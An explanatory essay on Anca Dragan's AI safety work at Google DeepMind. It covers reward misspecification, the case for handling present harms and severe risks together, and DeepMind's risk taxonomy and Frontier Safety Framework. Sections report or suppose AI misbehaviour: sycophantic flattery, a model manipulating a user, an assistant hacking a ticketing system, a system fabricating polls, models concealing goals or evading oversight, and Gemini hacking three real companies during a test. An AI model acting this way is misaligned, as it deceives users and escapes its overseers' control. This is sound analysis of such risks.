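# Anca Dragan on present harms and severe AI risks

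## How Dragan explains her move from robotics to Google DeepMind

Anca Dragan is a computer scientist and roboticist who directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, the laboratory that makes Google's Gemini models. She is on leave from an associate professorship at the University of California, Berkeley. Her job covers both present harms and severe risks, which many researchers treat as rival concerns. Present harms are those that AI systems already in use cause or help to cause, such as bad medical advice, bias and false information. Severe risks are possible harms from more capable AI that are large enough to damage society or humanity as a whole. Dragan holds that one safety effort should cover both, and she begins her account of how she came to worry about AI with robots.

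Her explanation uses a few technical terms. An agent is a machine or program that takes actions. A reward function, r(s, a), gives the score for taking action a when the world is in state s, and the agent looks for the behavior that maximizes the expected sum of r over all its steps. The designer therefore has to include everything they care about in r. For example, if a delivery robot earns points for speed but none for courtesy, its reward function doesn't encourage it to be courteous.

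Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want it to pursue. In her first-person biography on Underline's *Anca Dragan* page, Dragan describes it as "getting AI agents to do what people actually want". When nobody can write down the reward function, engineers can try to estimate it from human feedback. This estimate is called a reward model. Typically, people choose the better of two answers from a language model. Engineers then fit a function that gives higher scores to the kind of answer people chose, and train the language model to score well on it. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is how reward models became important for chatbots. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks.

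### Weak robots and a strong Go player

Dragan came to AI through mathematics. She competed in mathematics olympiads in Romania from the fifth grade, and in the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2020 episode *Anca Dragan*, she described robotics as a way to apply what she already knew and loved. According to an early profile, the Future of Life Institute's *Anca Dragan*, the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig drew her from computer science into AI. Safety is not the starting point in either account.

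Dragan's doctoral work at Carnegie Mellon was mostly about manipulation, meaning robots picking up and moving objects, but part of it concerned people's goals. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) describes a demonstration in which she steered a robot remotely while a Microsoft Kinect camera tracked her body. The robot followed her motions while trying to infer which object she wanted it to pick up. She says this is how she began asking what human goals are and how a machine could infer them from what people do.

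Early in her career, when she worked on inferring which object a person was reaching for, Dragan did not fear that a robot would pursue the wrong objective. In another talk, which the AI safety organisation FAR.AI published as *Optimized Misalignment*, she says this was because "robots just didn't work". (FAR.AI's website appears to have swapped this talk's title with that of her talk on errors in models of people.) Everyone knew that the robot should pick up the object without hitting anything, but it failed to pick up the object and it hit things. Roboticists could therefore pretend that the reward function "falls from the sky". In *AI agents that do what we want*, a report on a lecture Dragan gave at Berkeley in October 2023, Brown writes that she also said researchers simplified objectives so that the robots of the time could optimise them at all.

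After starting her laboratory at Berkeley, Dragan watched with colleagues there as DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the great Go players. She calls it "a little bit of a holy crap moment". Go has an unambiguous goal, since anyone can check whether a finished board is a win, and AlphaGo showed how far a machine could get with such a goal. She worried about what would happen when people applied the same growing capability to the real world, where no rules define winning.

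She places the match in 2015, but according to the listings around *AI Safety...Ok Doomer*, her episode of Google DeepMind's podcast, it took place in Seoul in March 2016. The error matters a little because she also says she began working on alignment in 2015, soon after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had popularized the idea of a machine that fills the world with paperclips because that is its goal. If she has that date right, the match cannot have started her interest in alignment, though it may well have made the problem feel urgent.

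Her own robots had not frightened her in this way. In her first year at Berkeley, she appeared on the cover of the engineering college's magazine with a robot that seemed to be pouring her a coffee. People had staged the effect, with one pouring liquid nitrogen while another blew air. Progress was happening in virtual agents, and she inferred from it that objectives would become a problem for all kinds of agents.

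### Goals that resisted writing down

Dragan also encountered this difficulty in a commercial product, the self-driving car. She rode in Google's car around 2014, while still a doctoral student, and years later remembered it making one right decision after another. She went on to spend a day a week for six years advising Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, on how to deploy a car that relied more and more on learning. Such a car should keep its passengers comfortable and not frighten anybody, but there is no formula for either requirement. Crossing a double line is illegal, at least in California, but sometimes any sensible person would want the car to do it, and the engineer has to specify when.

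Dorsa Sadigh, a former student of Dragan's who went on to Stanford, gave similar examples to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020). Cars that put safety above everything drive too slowly and brake so often that passengers feel sick. In San Francisco, she had often been stuck behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag in the wind, because its programmers had instructed it to avoid moving objects. Programmers could add an instruction for plastic bags, but they would still discover the next omission on the road.

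In Dragan's other example, someone tells a robot to clean up a room that contains a beautifully built house of cards. A person wouldn't think to mention the cards, so the robot has no obvious way to know that it should leave them standing. The instruction works for every room the speaker had in mind, but following it in this one could destroy the house of cards.

By January 2017 she was using this to criticise how her field defined its subject. In *Anca Dragan Interview* (Conn, 2017), she pointed out that AI researchers define a rational agent as one that maximises expected utility (the economist's word for much the same thing as reward) and take the utility as known. But "there is no gospel specifying utility", she said, and people, including AI experts, are bad at specifying it. She had just signed the Asilomar principles, guidelines from a conference on beneficial AI, but she doubted that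 anyone could turn them into good policy without much more nuance, because a law, like a reward function, has to fit situations its drafters never imagined.

The Berkeley laboratory responded by beginning to treat the reward function as something in a person's head rather than something the designer hands over. The agent sees only evidence of it: what people do, what they say and which of two options they prefer. In *AI Agents That Do What We Want*, Dragan (2023) attributes the change to better optimisation, which made it obvious that nobody could anticipate everything and write it down.

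Much of the work was by her students. Dylan Hadfield-Menell treated even a reward function written by a designer as evidence of what the designer wanted, to be interpreted in light of the situations it was written for. If the designer never pictured a house of cards, the robot can infer little about whether cards matter from their absence in the formula. In 2015 and 2016, Sadigh asked people which of two behaviours was better and learned a reward function from their answers, an approach Dragan identifies with what the field later called RLHF. Rohin Shah asked whether a robot could infer that people cared about a house of cards just from finding it still standing, since it would not survive long if they were indifferent to it.

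These methods rely heavily on the robot's uncertainty about what people want. Buteau, in *Lessons from Anca Dragan*, a second-hand compilation of her statements and papers, summarises one formulation as a cooperative game in which the human's reward function is the score for both players, but only the human knows it at the start. The robot then has a reason to ask questions and learn from corrections. It may even have a reason to leave its own off switch alone. A robot that is certain of its goal loses by letting someone switch it off, whereas an uncertain robot can treat a person reaching for the switch as evidence that it was about to do something unwanted. The argument depends on the robot being truly uncertain and on the person's reaction being informative. In a 2023 interview with Berkeley's computing college, which Buteau quotes, Dragan said that the obstacle used to be modelling the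 physical world and optimising, and that now "the bottleneck is more and more human understanding".

In the abstract of an undated talk, *Lessons from aligning robots to human preferences*, Dragan complains that the reward models behind large pretrained models fail to capture what people value, partly because they rely on features that are easier to learn and partly because they interpret the feedback incorrectly. She announced her new job in a talk whose technical subject was errors in the assumed link between what people choose and what they want.

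Dragan herself says the house of cards example is dated. Around 2015 she feared that the robot would lack common sense. By October 2024 she could describe the case to Gemini and expect it to infer that the person probably cared about the cards. By then she worried instead that training might steer a model towards something people would object to, even when the model can accurately predict their objections.

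### The announcement of December 2023

Dragan announced at a FAR.AI workshop that she was taking leave from Berkeley, where she had been a professor for eight years, to become director for AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Her role would cover both current and later models. She said she had worked on alignment at Berkeley "initially through robotics because robots needed to be aligned", and described robotics as "an excuse to do alignment in the near term". She explained the move by saying that "with capability increases, it's time for me to contribute alignment work in industry".

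Dragan's explanation is brief for such a large change. She did not argue that universities had become the wrong place for the research, and she did not forecast AGI. The rest of her story provides part of the explanation. Someone who thinks a badly chosen objective does little damage in a weak machine and a lot in a strong one has a reason to work on strong machines, and by the end of 2023 companies were building them.

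The remark about an excuse needs a little caution, because it fits her Berkeley years, when she was publishing on learned rewards and discussing value alignment in interviews, but not her doctoral years, when by her own account robots worked too poorly for objectives to trouble her. In *What to optimize for*, her abstract for a July 2025 lecture at the machine learning conference ICML, Dragan describes a more continuous path. She traces her work from a robot arm through virtual assistants and self-driving cars to Gemini back to an intuition she had as a graduate student, that deciding what a machine should optimise is a deeper and harder problem than getting it to optimise well. The two versions are compatible if the intuition came first and the alarm later. Still, she wrote the abstract looking back from her latest post, and careers tend to look more single-minded in hindsight. The 2017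 interview is better evidence that the concern predates the job, since she had no DeepMind post to explain at the time.

In July 2026, FAR.AI's profile page, *Anca Dragan*, still listed her as director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, alongside her Berkeley professorship. The DeepMind Institute, a platform that researchers at Google and Google DeepMind set up for essays on AGI, has published a piece by her and Shah on keeping AI models' written reasoning open to inspection.

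### What she thought about AGI

Dragan's view of how close AGI might be seems to have shifted. On a second Future of Life Institute page, also titled *Anca Dragan*, she explained why she cares about existential safety and wrote that she was "highly skeptical" that one could extrapolate from current progress in AI to general AI anytime soon. The page is undated, but it is probably later than the January 2017 interview, because it lists her as an associate professor and she was still an assistant professor that month. In April 2025, she and colleagues put their names to a Google DeepMind post that said AGI could arrive "within the coming years".

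Dragan wrote the first statement for herself, while the second is a company text with several signatories. The company text treats AGI as a possibility to prepare for and doesn't predict a date, but someone who thought AGI was remote would have had trouble signing it. Her colleagues have since become more explicit. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026), writing for DeepMind's AGI safety team, say they want to cover the case in which near-future Gemini models themselves drive AI research. But the post describes the team's planning and doesn't mention Dragan.

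Dragan was concerned about catastrophe before this change. In the same sceptical statement, she said that current ways of building AI could not reliably avoid side effects, and that these could be catastrophic for society even with "capable yet narrow AI tools". A narrow tool does a limited job, such as driving a car or choosing what people see in a feed, and on her account it can do great damage if it is powerful enough and has the wrong objective. In 2017 she also compared an arms race in autonomous weapons, which do not require AGI, to cheap and easily available nuclear weapons. Her earlier argument therefore does not depend on forecasts of AGI, though accepting them gives a reason to think the problem more pressing.

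## Why she treats present harms and severe risks as one job

In October 2024, almost a year into her DeepMind post, Dragan told an audience of AI safety researchers that she looked after both "current system safety" and what the company calls "AGI safety and alignment". She asked of current and later models alike, "As capabilities evolve, how do we make everything stay safe?" On this description, a model moves gradually from causing present harms to posing severe risks as it becomes more capable, and somebody has to keep it safe throughout.

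DeepMind has presented her work in the same way. In their description of *AI Safety...Ok Doomer*, the August 2024 podcast episode with the mathematician Hannah Fry, the producers ask both whether AI can work for everyone and how to prevent existential threats, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. But these questions come from the producers, who don't explain why one person should handle both.

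Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) came closer to giving a reason in an April blog post, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*. They wrote that learning more about present-day harms and how to reduce them improves their understanding of "longer-term severe harms and how to prevent them". They also described AGI safety as complementing the company's work on harmful content, bias and transparency.

That is a brief justification, and it comes from a company post with four signatories. A fuller version of the case needs four premises, some of which have to be reconstructed:

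1. Weak and strong systems fail in the same ways. Dragan says this herself about systems trained towards slightly wrong goals. Extending it to other present harms is a reconstruction.
2. Studying present harms teaches people how to prevent severe ones. Dragan and her three co-signatories say this in the 2025 post.
3. Both concerns involve the same models and many of the same people. This is a reconstruction from her description of her job.
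4. Severe harms are too serious to wait for. This too is in the co-signed post.

### What today's faults can teach

Dragan's examples of current faults are deliberately minor. In one, raters like seeing a few emojis in a chatbot's answers, and training on their ratings might produce a model that puts emojis in everything. She also described asking a model whether it would make people think they were happy if real improvements were too costly. The model refused because the happiness would be fake when she asked for a yes or no with an explanation, but it agreed when she asked for only a yes or no.

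Dragan sees these faults as the same kind of problem as the scenario that worries her, in which people infer a goal that isn't quite right and a system then pursues it. "It's happening right now, except for two things", she said. Current models couldn't do anything very consequential, and they weren't good at pursuing their goals in unfamiliar situations.

This supports the first premise well for mistaken goals, but many present harms have another cause. Someone who uses an image generator to make deepfake pornography gets what they asked for. A better account of human preferences might help the model refuse, but the harm begins with the user's intention. Biased decisions can come from biased records, even when the system does what its designers asked. A team that studied only mistaken goals would miss much of what people mean by present harms.

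The premise also has a limit when applied to severe risks. Dragan expects a capable model with a wrong goal to have a reason to hide what it is doing, because people would otherwise stop it. Researchers can learn how training produces a wrong goal by studying a chatbot that overuses emojis, but the chatbot doesn't hide this, so studying it gives them little practice in catching a system that conceals its goal.

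Dragan and colleagues illustrate their claim about these lessons with the example of misuse. People now use generative AI to produce harmful content and spread inaccurate information, and more advanced systems might influence public beliefs and behaviour much more strongly. This example shows how a harm could grow, but it doesn't include a remedy that works at both scales. A better example elsewhere in the post is a principle from their work on agents, that a person should check consequential actions before the system carries them out. They say this principle informs their approach to AGI. A company can try it on an agent that books travel and find out, at low cost, which actions people want to approve and whether they read what they are approving.

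Jan Brauner, who co-wrote a paper on extreme risks with Dragan, has made the same connection. In an August 2023 article for TIME, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, he and fellow AI researcher Alan Chan argued that addressing current problems could help prevent threats of extinction.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) links present harms to severe risks in a different way, arguing that harms from existing AI may magnify other existential risks. A society flooded with false information, for instance, would presumably handle a nuclear crisis or a pandemic worse. If so, reducing present harms lowers severe risks directly, even if nobody learns anything about AGI from the work. Dragan could accept this argument, but it would justify work on present harms by any competent team, even one unconnected to hers.

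### Acting before the harm appears

Dragan and colleagues write that the potential severity of future harm "necessitates proactive safety and security measures", and that with technology this powerful people must take even a small possibility of harm seriously. As in insurance, the expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by the damage it would do, so severe enough damage can justify precautions even when the harm is unlikely. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on how the public discusses risk, has the same idea in its title, that the bigger the possible disaster, the less likely it needs to be to deserve attention.

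This premise is in tension with the claim that present harms are useful to learn from. People learn from present harms largely by letting some of them happen. For example, programmers can correct a car that stops for plastic bags once they have seen it do so. After a severe harm, nobody may be able to make the correction, and even if somebody could, the damage already done would be unacceptable.

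The two premises are still compatible, since a team can practise on small harms and use what it learns to prevent large ones. But a company that changes how its chatbot answers medical questions can count the bad answers before and after the change, while it can't count the catastrophes it has prevented. A method that worked well on present harms could therefore fail on severe ones without anybody noticing in time.

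Developers try to fill this gap by testing models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, before those abilities cause damage. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Inside Google DeepMind’s effort to understand its own creations* that the company was building systems to catch potentially dangerous leaps in capability, and in 2025 Dragan and colleagues said that it regularly evaluated Gemini for them. Such tests give much more evidence about what a model could do than about whether the safeguards would hold against a determined attacker or a model trying to get around them.

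Rohin Shah, who runs AGI safety and alignment at DeepMind, thought in 2026 that testing before release matters more for present harms than for dangerous capabilities. This is his view, not Dragan's. One reason to agree is that a chatbot can't give patients bad advice until they can use it, whereas a dangerous capability exists as soon as training produces it, and someone who steals the model can use it before release. If Shah is right, a single team can still handle both concerns, but it can't rely on one round of tests before each release.

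Some sceptics deny that severe harms would come so suddenly. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt a technology. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of harm than build policy around the prospect of superintelligence. Slow adoption would leave more time to learn from mistakes, which would support Dragan's second premise and weaken her fourth. But it would protect less against misuse, because an attacker with a capable model doesn't have to wait for hospitals and ministries to adopt it.

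### The quarrel between ethics and safety

Dragan's position puts her in the middle of what she calls "a big debate, especially between ethics and AI safety". Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harms such as bias and surveillance, and many regard talk of catastrophe as a distraction. In her 2024 talk she contrasted Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who accuses AI laboratories of playing dice with humanity's future, with Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who wants policy based on "science, not science fiction". She thought really smart people were "essentially talking past each other", and proposed getting as clear as possible about the technical paths by which an AI system might cause harm.

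That would be a good answer to Ng, who complains that the feared events are fanciful. It is a weaker answer to the other critic she mentioned, the journal Nature. In 2023 its editors objected to talk of a future AI doomsday for two main reasons, given in an extract in AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete for it, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. They also argued that it lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and leaves out other communities. A detailed account of how a model might acquire a dangerous goal doesn't address either complaint, and it might even strengthen the second when it comes from a director at Google.

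But the editors also warned that a race to build AI-powered military technology was already raising the risk of catastrophic conflict, a danger Dragan had pointed out in 2017. They differ from her mainly over which severe risks deserve attention and who gets to define them.

Dragan had already taken a public position by co-authoring *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), published in its final form in Science in May 2024. The paper calls for large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. It also calls for companies to commit in advance to specific safety measures if their models show specific dangerous abilities. Funding safety and ethical use together puts both camps' concerns into one budget, though the paper doesn't specify how to divide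 it.

The paper lists Dragan's affiliation as Berkeley, although she was at DeepMind by the time Science published it. She therefore endorsed a demanding standard for companies like her employer, but her endorsement doesn't commit Google to meeting it.

Philosophers have since examined the dispute more closely. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) criticises the habit of defining the field by catastrophic harms from future systems, and argues that the best conception of AI safety has no sharp boundary between catastrophic risks and others. The paper reaches this position, which is close to Dragan's, by asking what the field is for. Researchers who accept it still have to decide which risks to work on first.

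*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from current harms, and finds its causal steps doubtful. Critics say this talk increased hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased the investment, and faster development then made more people worry. The paper concedes that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from current harms, but questions whether they owe their prominence to talk of existential risk.

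The sceptics' argument is still about institutions. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human-like, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential agendas for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented social, political, economic and environmental harms. A regulator has limited staff, so time spent on hypothetical models leaves less time for an unfair welfare algorithm.

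### An experiment on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in style.

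Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. Reading about existential risks raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms, and in the first study it even raised their ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. Across the groups, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones and about equally serious if they occurred.

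One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some effects will appear by chance. After adjustment for the number of tests, this one just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). In the larger third study, the estimate was slightly positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

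The experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry that a few alarming headlines can use up, though years of such headlines might have a different effect. Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich press release that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'", which is also Dragan's view. But the study measured the concerns of survey participants, who were not allocating a budget. Nature's editors and Domínguez Hernández were criticizing firms, experts and governments, so *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions.

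### Where Google put its responsibility staff

Within Google, the two concerns clearly share models, since Gemini is both the product in use and the system that DeepMind tests for dangerous abilities. The people working on them are organised less as a single group. In 2025, Dragan and colleagues described an AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, which analyses the risks of AGI, and a separate Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles. The two councils work closely together, but a company that saw present harms and severe risks as one job might not have needed both.

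In April 2024, four months after Dragan announced her move, Google brought some of these people closer together. Pichai, the chief executive, told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google's research division would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He expected the change to strengthen the feedback between models, products and users. This is much the same reasoning as Dragan's third premise, applied to how teams are organised. The consolidation was partial, because Google had recently moved other responsibility teams to its central Trust and Safety group, where it was investing more in testing.

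Reports in August 2026 described a move in the opposite direction. According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), Google was transferring a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs in early September, closer to the staff who handle lobbying and public policy. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* credits the Wall Street Journal with the original story. The transfer followed changes to DeepMind's leadership, which Pichai and Hassabis announced on 5 August in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026).

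Some staff feared that the team would lose independence and access, and would become worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. These are predictions, and the team may yet keep the access it needs. The transfer also does not show that Google had divided Dragan's own job, since her organisation, AI safety and alignment, has a different name and remit. But if being near the models helped responsibility staff in 2024, moving them away would hinder work on both present harms and severe risks, because the staff's fears about cybersecurity threats concern both.

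## What she means by misuse and misalignment

In her October 2024 talk, Dragan sorted the threats she thinks about into four kinds: misuse, systemic risks, accidents and optimised misalignment. She mentioned cyber weapons, superhuman persuasion and power seeking alongside misuse, apparently as examples. An accident, in her sense, happens when people give an AI system power over consequential decisions and it unintentionally causes a bad outcome. Optimised misalignment happens when a system competently pursues a goal that is not quite what people want.

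In April 2025, Google DeepMind published a similar list in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Dragan is the last of its thirty authors, so its wording is weak evidence of how she would put things on her own. "Structural" means roughly what she means by "systemic", and mistakes are what she calls accidents. The larger difference is that the paper lists misalignment where Dragan listed optimised misalignment. A chatbot that flatters its users is misaligned in the paper's sense even if it is poor at pursuing goals, whereas the threat in her talk requires a capable system.

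### Who intends the harm

Shah and colleagues define their four areas as follows:

- Misuse: a user intentionally uses the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the AI system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent.
- Mistakes: the system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm, without knowing that they would have harmful consequences the developer did not intend.
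- Structural risks: harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, where better conduct by any one person, or better alignment or safeguards in any one system, would not have been enough to prevent the harm.

The areas differ in who, if anyone, intends the harm. In misuse the user intends it, and in misalignment the AI system does, while mistakes and structural risks involve no bad intent. Mistakes cause harm quickly, whereas structural risks build up slowly enough that people could, in principle, counteract them.

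The same type of damage can fall into different categories. A blackout is misuse if a hacker uses an AI system to cause it, but a mistake if an AI agent running the power grid overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Checking customers' identities would help only against the hacker. Shah and colleagues chose their categories to match remedies, which is also why they have no separate category for loss of control over AI. They treat it as misuse when a person causes it deliberately, as misalignment when the system takes control against people's wishes, and as a structural risk when people gradually hand over their decisions.

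They warn that the areas don't cover everything and also overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers.

The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment, and gives less attention to mistakes because they involve no adversary looking for gaps in the defences. Ordinary safety engineering has made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely, and Shah and colleagues expect it to work about as well for errors by AI. They see two possible exceptions. An AI scientist could develop a destructive technology without realising what it was, and military competition could push armed forces into using AI where the stakes are extreme.

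### How much a system has to know

In the blog post announcing the paper, Dragan and colleagues defined misalignment more broadly, as occurring when an AI system "pursues a goal that is different from human intentions". This definition doesn't require that the system cause harm, that it do so knowingly, or that the intentions be the developer's. Each of those requirements would move some cases out of misalignment and into another category.

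The chatbot that puts emojis in everything is misaligned by the blog post's definition because it pursues a goal nobody intended. It isn't misaligned by the paper's definition unless the emojis harm someone. A robot that sweeps away a house of cards without knowing that anybody valued it is also misaligned by the blog post's definition, but on a plain reading of the paper it has made a mistake. If the robot could predict that someone would object and went ahead anyway, it would be misaligned by both definitions.

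"Knowingly" is shorthand, though, so the plain reading is too simple. In their full definition, Shah and colleagues call behaviour misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is one present in the system or its training, such as a flawed reward function or skewed data, even if the system can't put it into words. An extrinsic reason lies in the surroundings. In the paper's example, a system jokes about death to a user because nobody has told it that the user is at a funeral. Under the full definition, the ignorant robot may be misaligned after all, since the fault lay in a reward function that left out the cards. The definition is therefore broader than it looks, and "knowingly" is misleading, because people don't usually say that someone acts knowingly on a bias they have never noticed.

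In the paper, both misuse and misalignment require somebody or something to act against the developer's intent. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a bomb frustrates its user but does what its developer wants, so the refusal isn't misalignment. Neither definition covers a company that deliberately builds a system to do harm and uses it for that purpose.

Shah and colleagues also classify as structural some problems that other researchers call alignment. These include most of the harms that arise when many AI systems serve many people who want different things.

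### Present forms, severe forms and remedies

Misuse and misalignment both have forms that people already encounter and forms that would be severe. These examples come from Shah and colleagues:

| | Present form | Severe form |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A fraudster uses AI to impersonate someone in a scam call | An attacker uses AI to develop a biological weapon or cripple critical infrastructure |
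| Misalignment | An assistant praises an argument because the user likes it | A system pursues a long-term goal that it knows people don't want, and deliberately disempowers them to achieve it |

The flattery can be strong. In one experiment they cite, a model judging an argument agreed with the user's stated view 80% of the time.

To prevent severe misuse, a developer first tests whether the model can help with it. Nobody can ethically let an amateur try to build a weapon with a chatbot's help, so testers use stand-in tasks and infer the danger from the model's scores. If the model is capable enough, the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, watches for suspicious use and may restrict the dangerous abilities to vetted users. The developer also has to protect the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, because a thief can retrain the model to stop refusing.

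Google made this approach company policy in its Frontier Safety Framework. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the third version in September 2025, and version 3.1 followed in April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing about it. The misuse levels cover cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. For all of them, the company recommends protecting the model's weights against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

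Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds for harms that are significant but not severe. A model reaches the one for misalignment when it understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company then periodically assesses the risk, including from internal use of the model. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement, but criticises it for still relying on the company's own judgement with limited external accountability.

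The main remedy for misalignment is better human oversight of training. People can train a system towards good answers only if they can recognise them, which becomes difficult once the system is more capable than they are. Shah and colleagues propose using AI to help, for instance by having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. In case training fails, they also propose having other AI systems monitor the model and pass doubtful cases on for closer review.

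Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think techniques without this drawback are possible in principle. A system that reliably does what its user wants will also help a terrorist. Aligning the system with the developer's intent instead reduces this problem, since the developer can want it to refuse such requests. But someone who stole the weights and removed the refusals would have a very obedient system, so protecting the weights matters more as alignment improves.

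### Cinema seats and persuasion

Dragan and colleagues illustrate misalignment with an assistant that someone asks to book cinema tickets. The assistant might hack into the ticketing system and take seats that other people already occupy. The user wanted seats but never considered this way of getting them, so the assistant's goal differs from the user's intention. A capable assistant could also predict that its developer would object, which makes this misalignment by the paper's definition as well. If the user had asked for the break-in, it would be misuse, though the same people would lose their seats. It would be a mistake only if the assistant lacked some fact about its surroundings, such as that the seats were already taken.

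Persuasion can also be either misuse or misalignment. A political operator who orders a model to deceive voters is misusing it. But in her 2024 talk Dragan also described a model that tries to book a table at a full restaurant and, instead of admitting that it can't, persuades the user to want to eat somewhere else. The user gets a table and gives a thumbs up, though nobody told the model to persuade them. Shah and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a system helping to plan a city talks the planners into its preferred layout, fabricates polls in favour of it and hides the complaints.

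Google's Framework lists harmful manipulation only as a form of misuse. This classification matters more for remedies than for testing. A test of whether a model can change people's beliefs measures that ability regardless of who would use it, but banning the political operator's account would not help in the restaurant case.

### The Gemini incidents of 2026

A real case is harder to classify. In May 2026, Gemini models entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test run by Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. According to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, the exercise's fictional company had the same name as a real one, and the model had internet access that Irregular hadn't meant to give it. Irregular told the affected labs in late July. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*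 (2026) reports that Google decided the incidents didn't require public disclosure. Google confirmed them in September, after the Wall Street Journal broke the story.

Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, gave the company's account in a statement carried by The Express Tribune's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). She said the model treated the three sites as within the scope of its test and stopped hacking in all three cases. Google made sure the companies knew, and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing.

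If that is right, the incidents look like mistakes in which the model misidentified its setting, much like the system that joked at a funeral. Sabin reports that it stopped as soon as it identified the companies as real. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, also blames human error and adds that Gemini reportedly took no information from the systems.

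It could still count as misalignment if training had rewarded success in such exercises so strongly that the model gave too little weight to signs that its targets were real. The cause would then be intrinsic, and the paper's full definition would apply. Adkins herself said that the events highlight "the importance of training powerful AI models to act responsibly", which would be an odd lesson if the test's set-up were the only fault. Settling this would require a detailed record of what the model saw before it stopped. "Mistake" is the better description on the published facts, but those come mostly from the companies responsible.

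Either way, the incidents weaken the paper's case for worrying less about mistakes. Shah and colleagues count on practices such as testing to keep mistakes from doing severe harm, but here a test went wrong.

### Harms without an adversary

One objection to these categories is that they focus mostly on harms that involve an adversary, while many present harms, such as bias and the concentration of power, are structural.

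The objection is only partly right about bias. Shah and colleagues' first example of misalignment is a system that disproportionately rejects loan applications from minority groups, and their definition covers systems that learned to do so from biased records. But they limit their remedies to severe harms, and they don't count any harm that happens regularly as severe. Unfair loan decisions happen regularly, so the programme leaves out bias. Each incident is too small to qualify, even though a great many together could do a lot of damage to a society.

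The objection is stronger for the concentration of power. The paper puts part of this problem under misuse, because automation makes a bad actor less dependent on people who might refuse to help. But it lists growing inequality, entrenched dictatorship and the gradual transfer of political and economic responsibilities to AI as structural risks, which it leaves out of scope. A developer that used its own system to gain power would fall outside the definition of misuse.

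In 2024, Dragan candidly said of systemic risks, "I personally find these really hard", and moved on to optimised misalignment. Difficulty alone is no reason to give a problem less attention, but Shah and colleagues offer better reasons. Structural risks often need a separate remedy each, many of the remedies require new norms or institutions, and deciding what counts as a solution may take a wider political debate. They describe governance as at least as important as the technical work, and argue that the technical work can support it. If developers could train a model towards any target, for example, regulators could hold models to standards that are hard to specify precisely.

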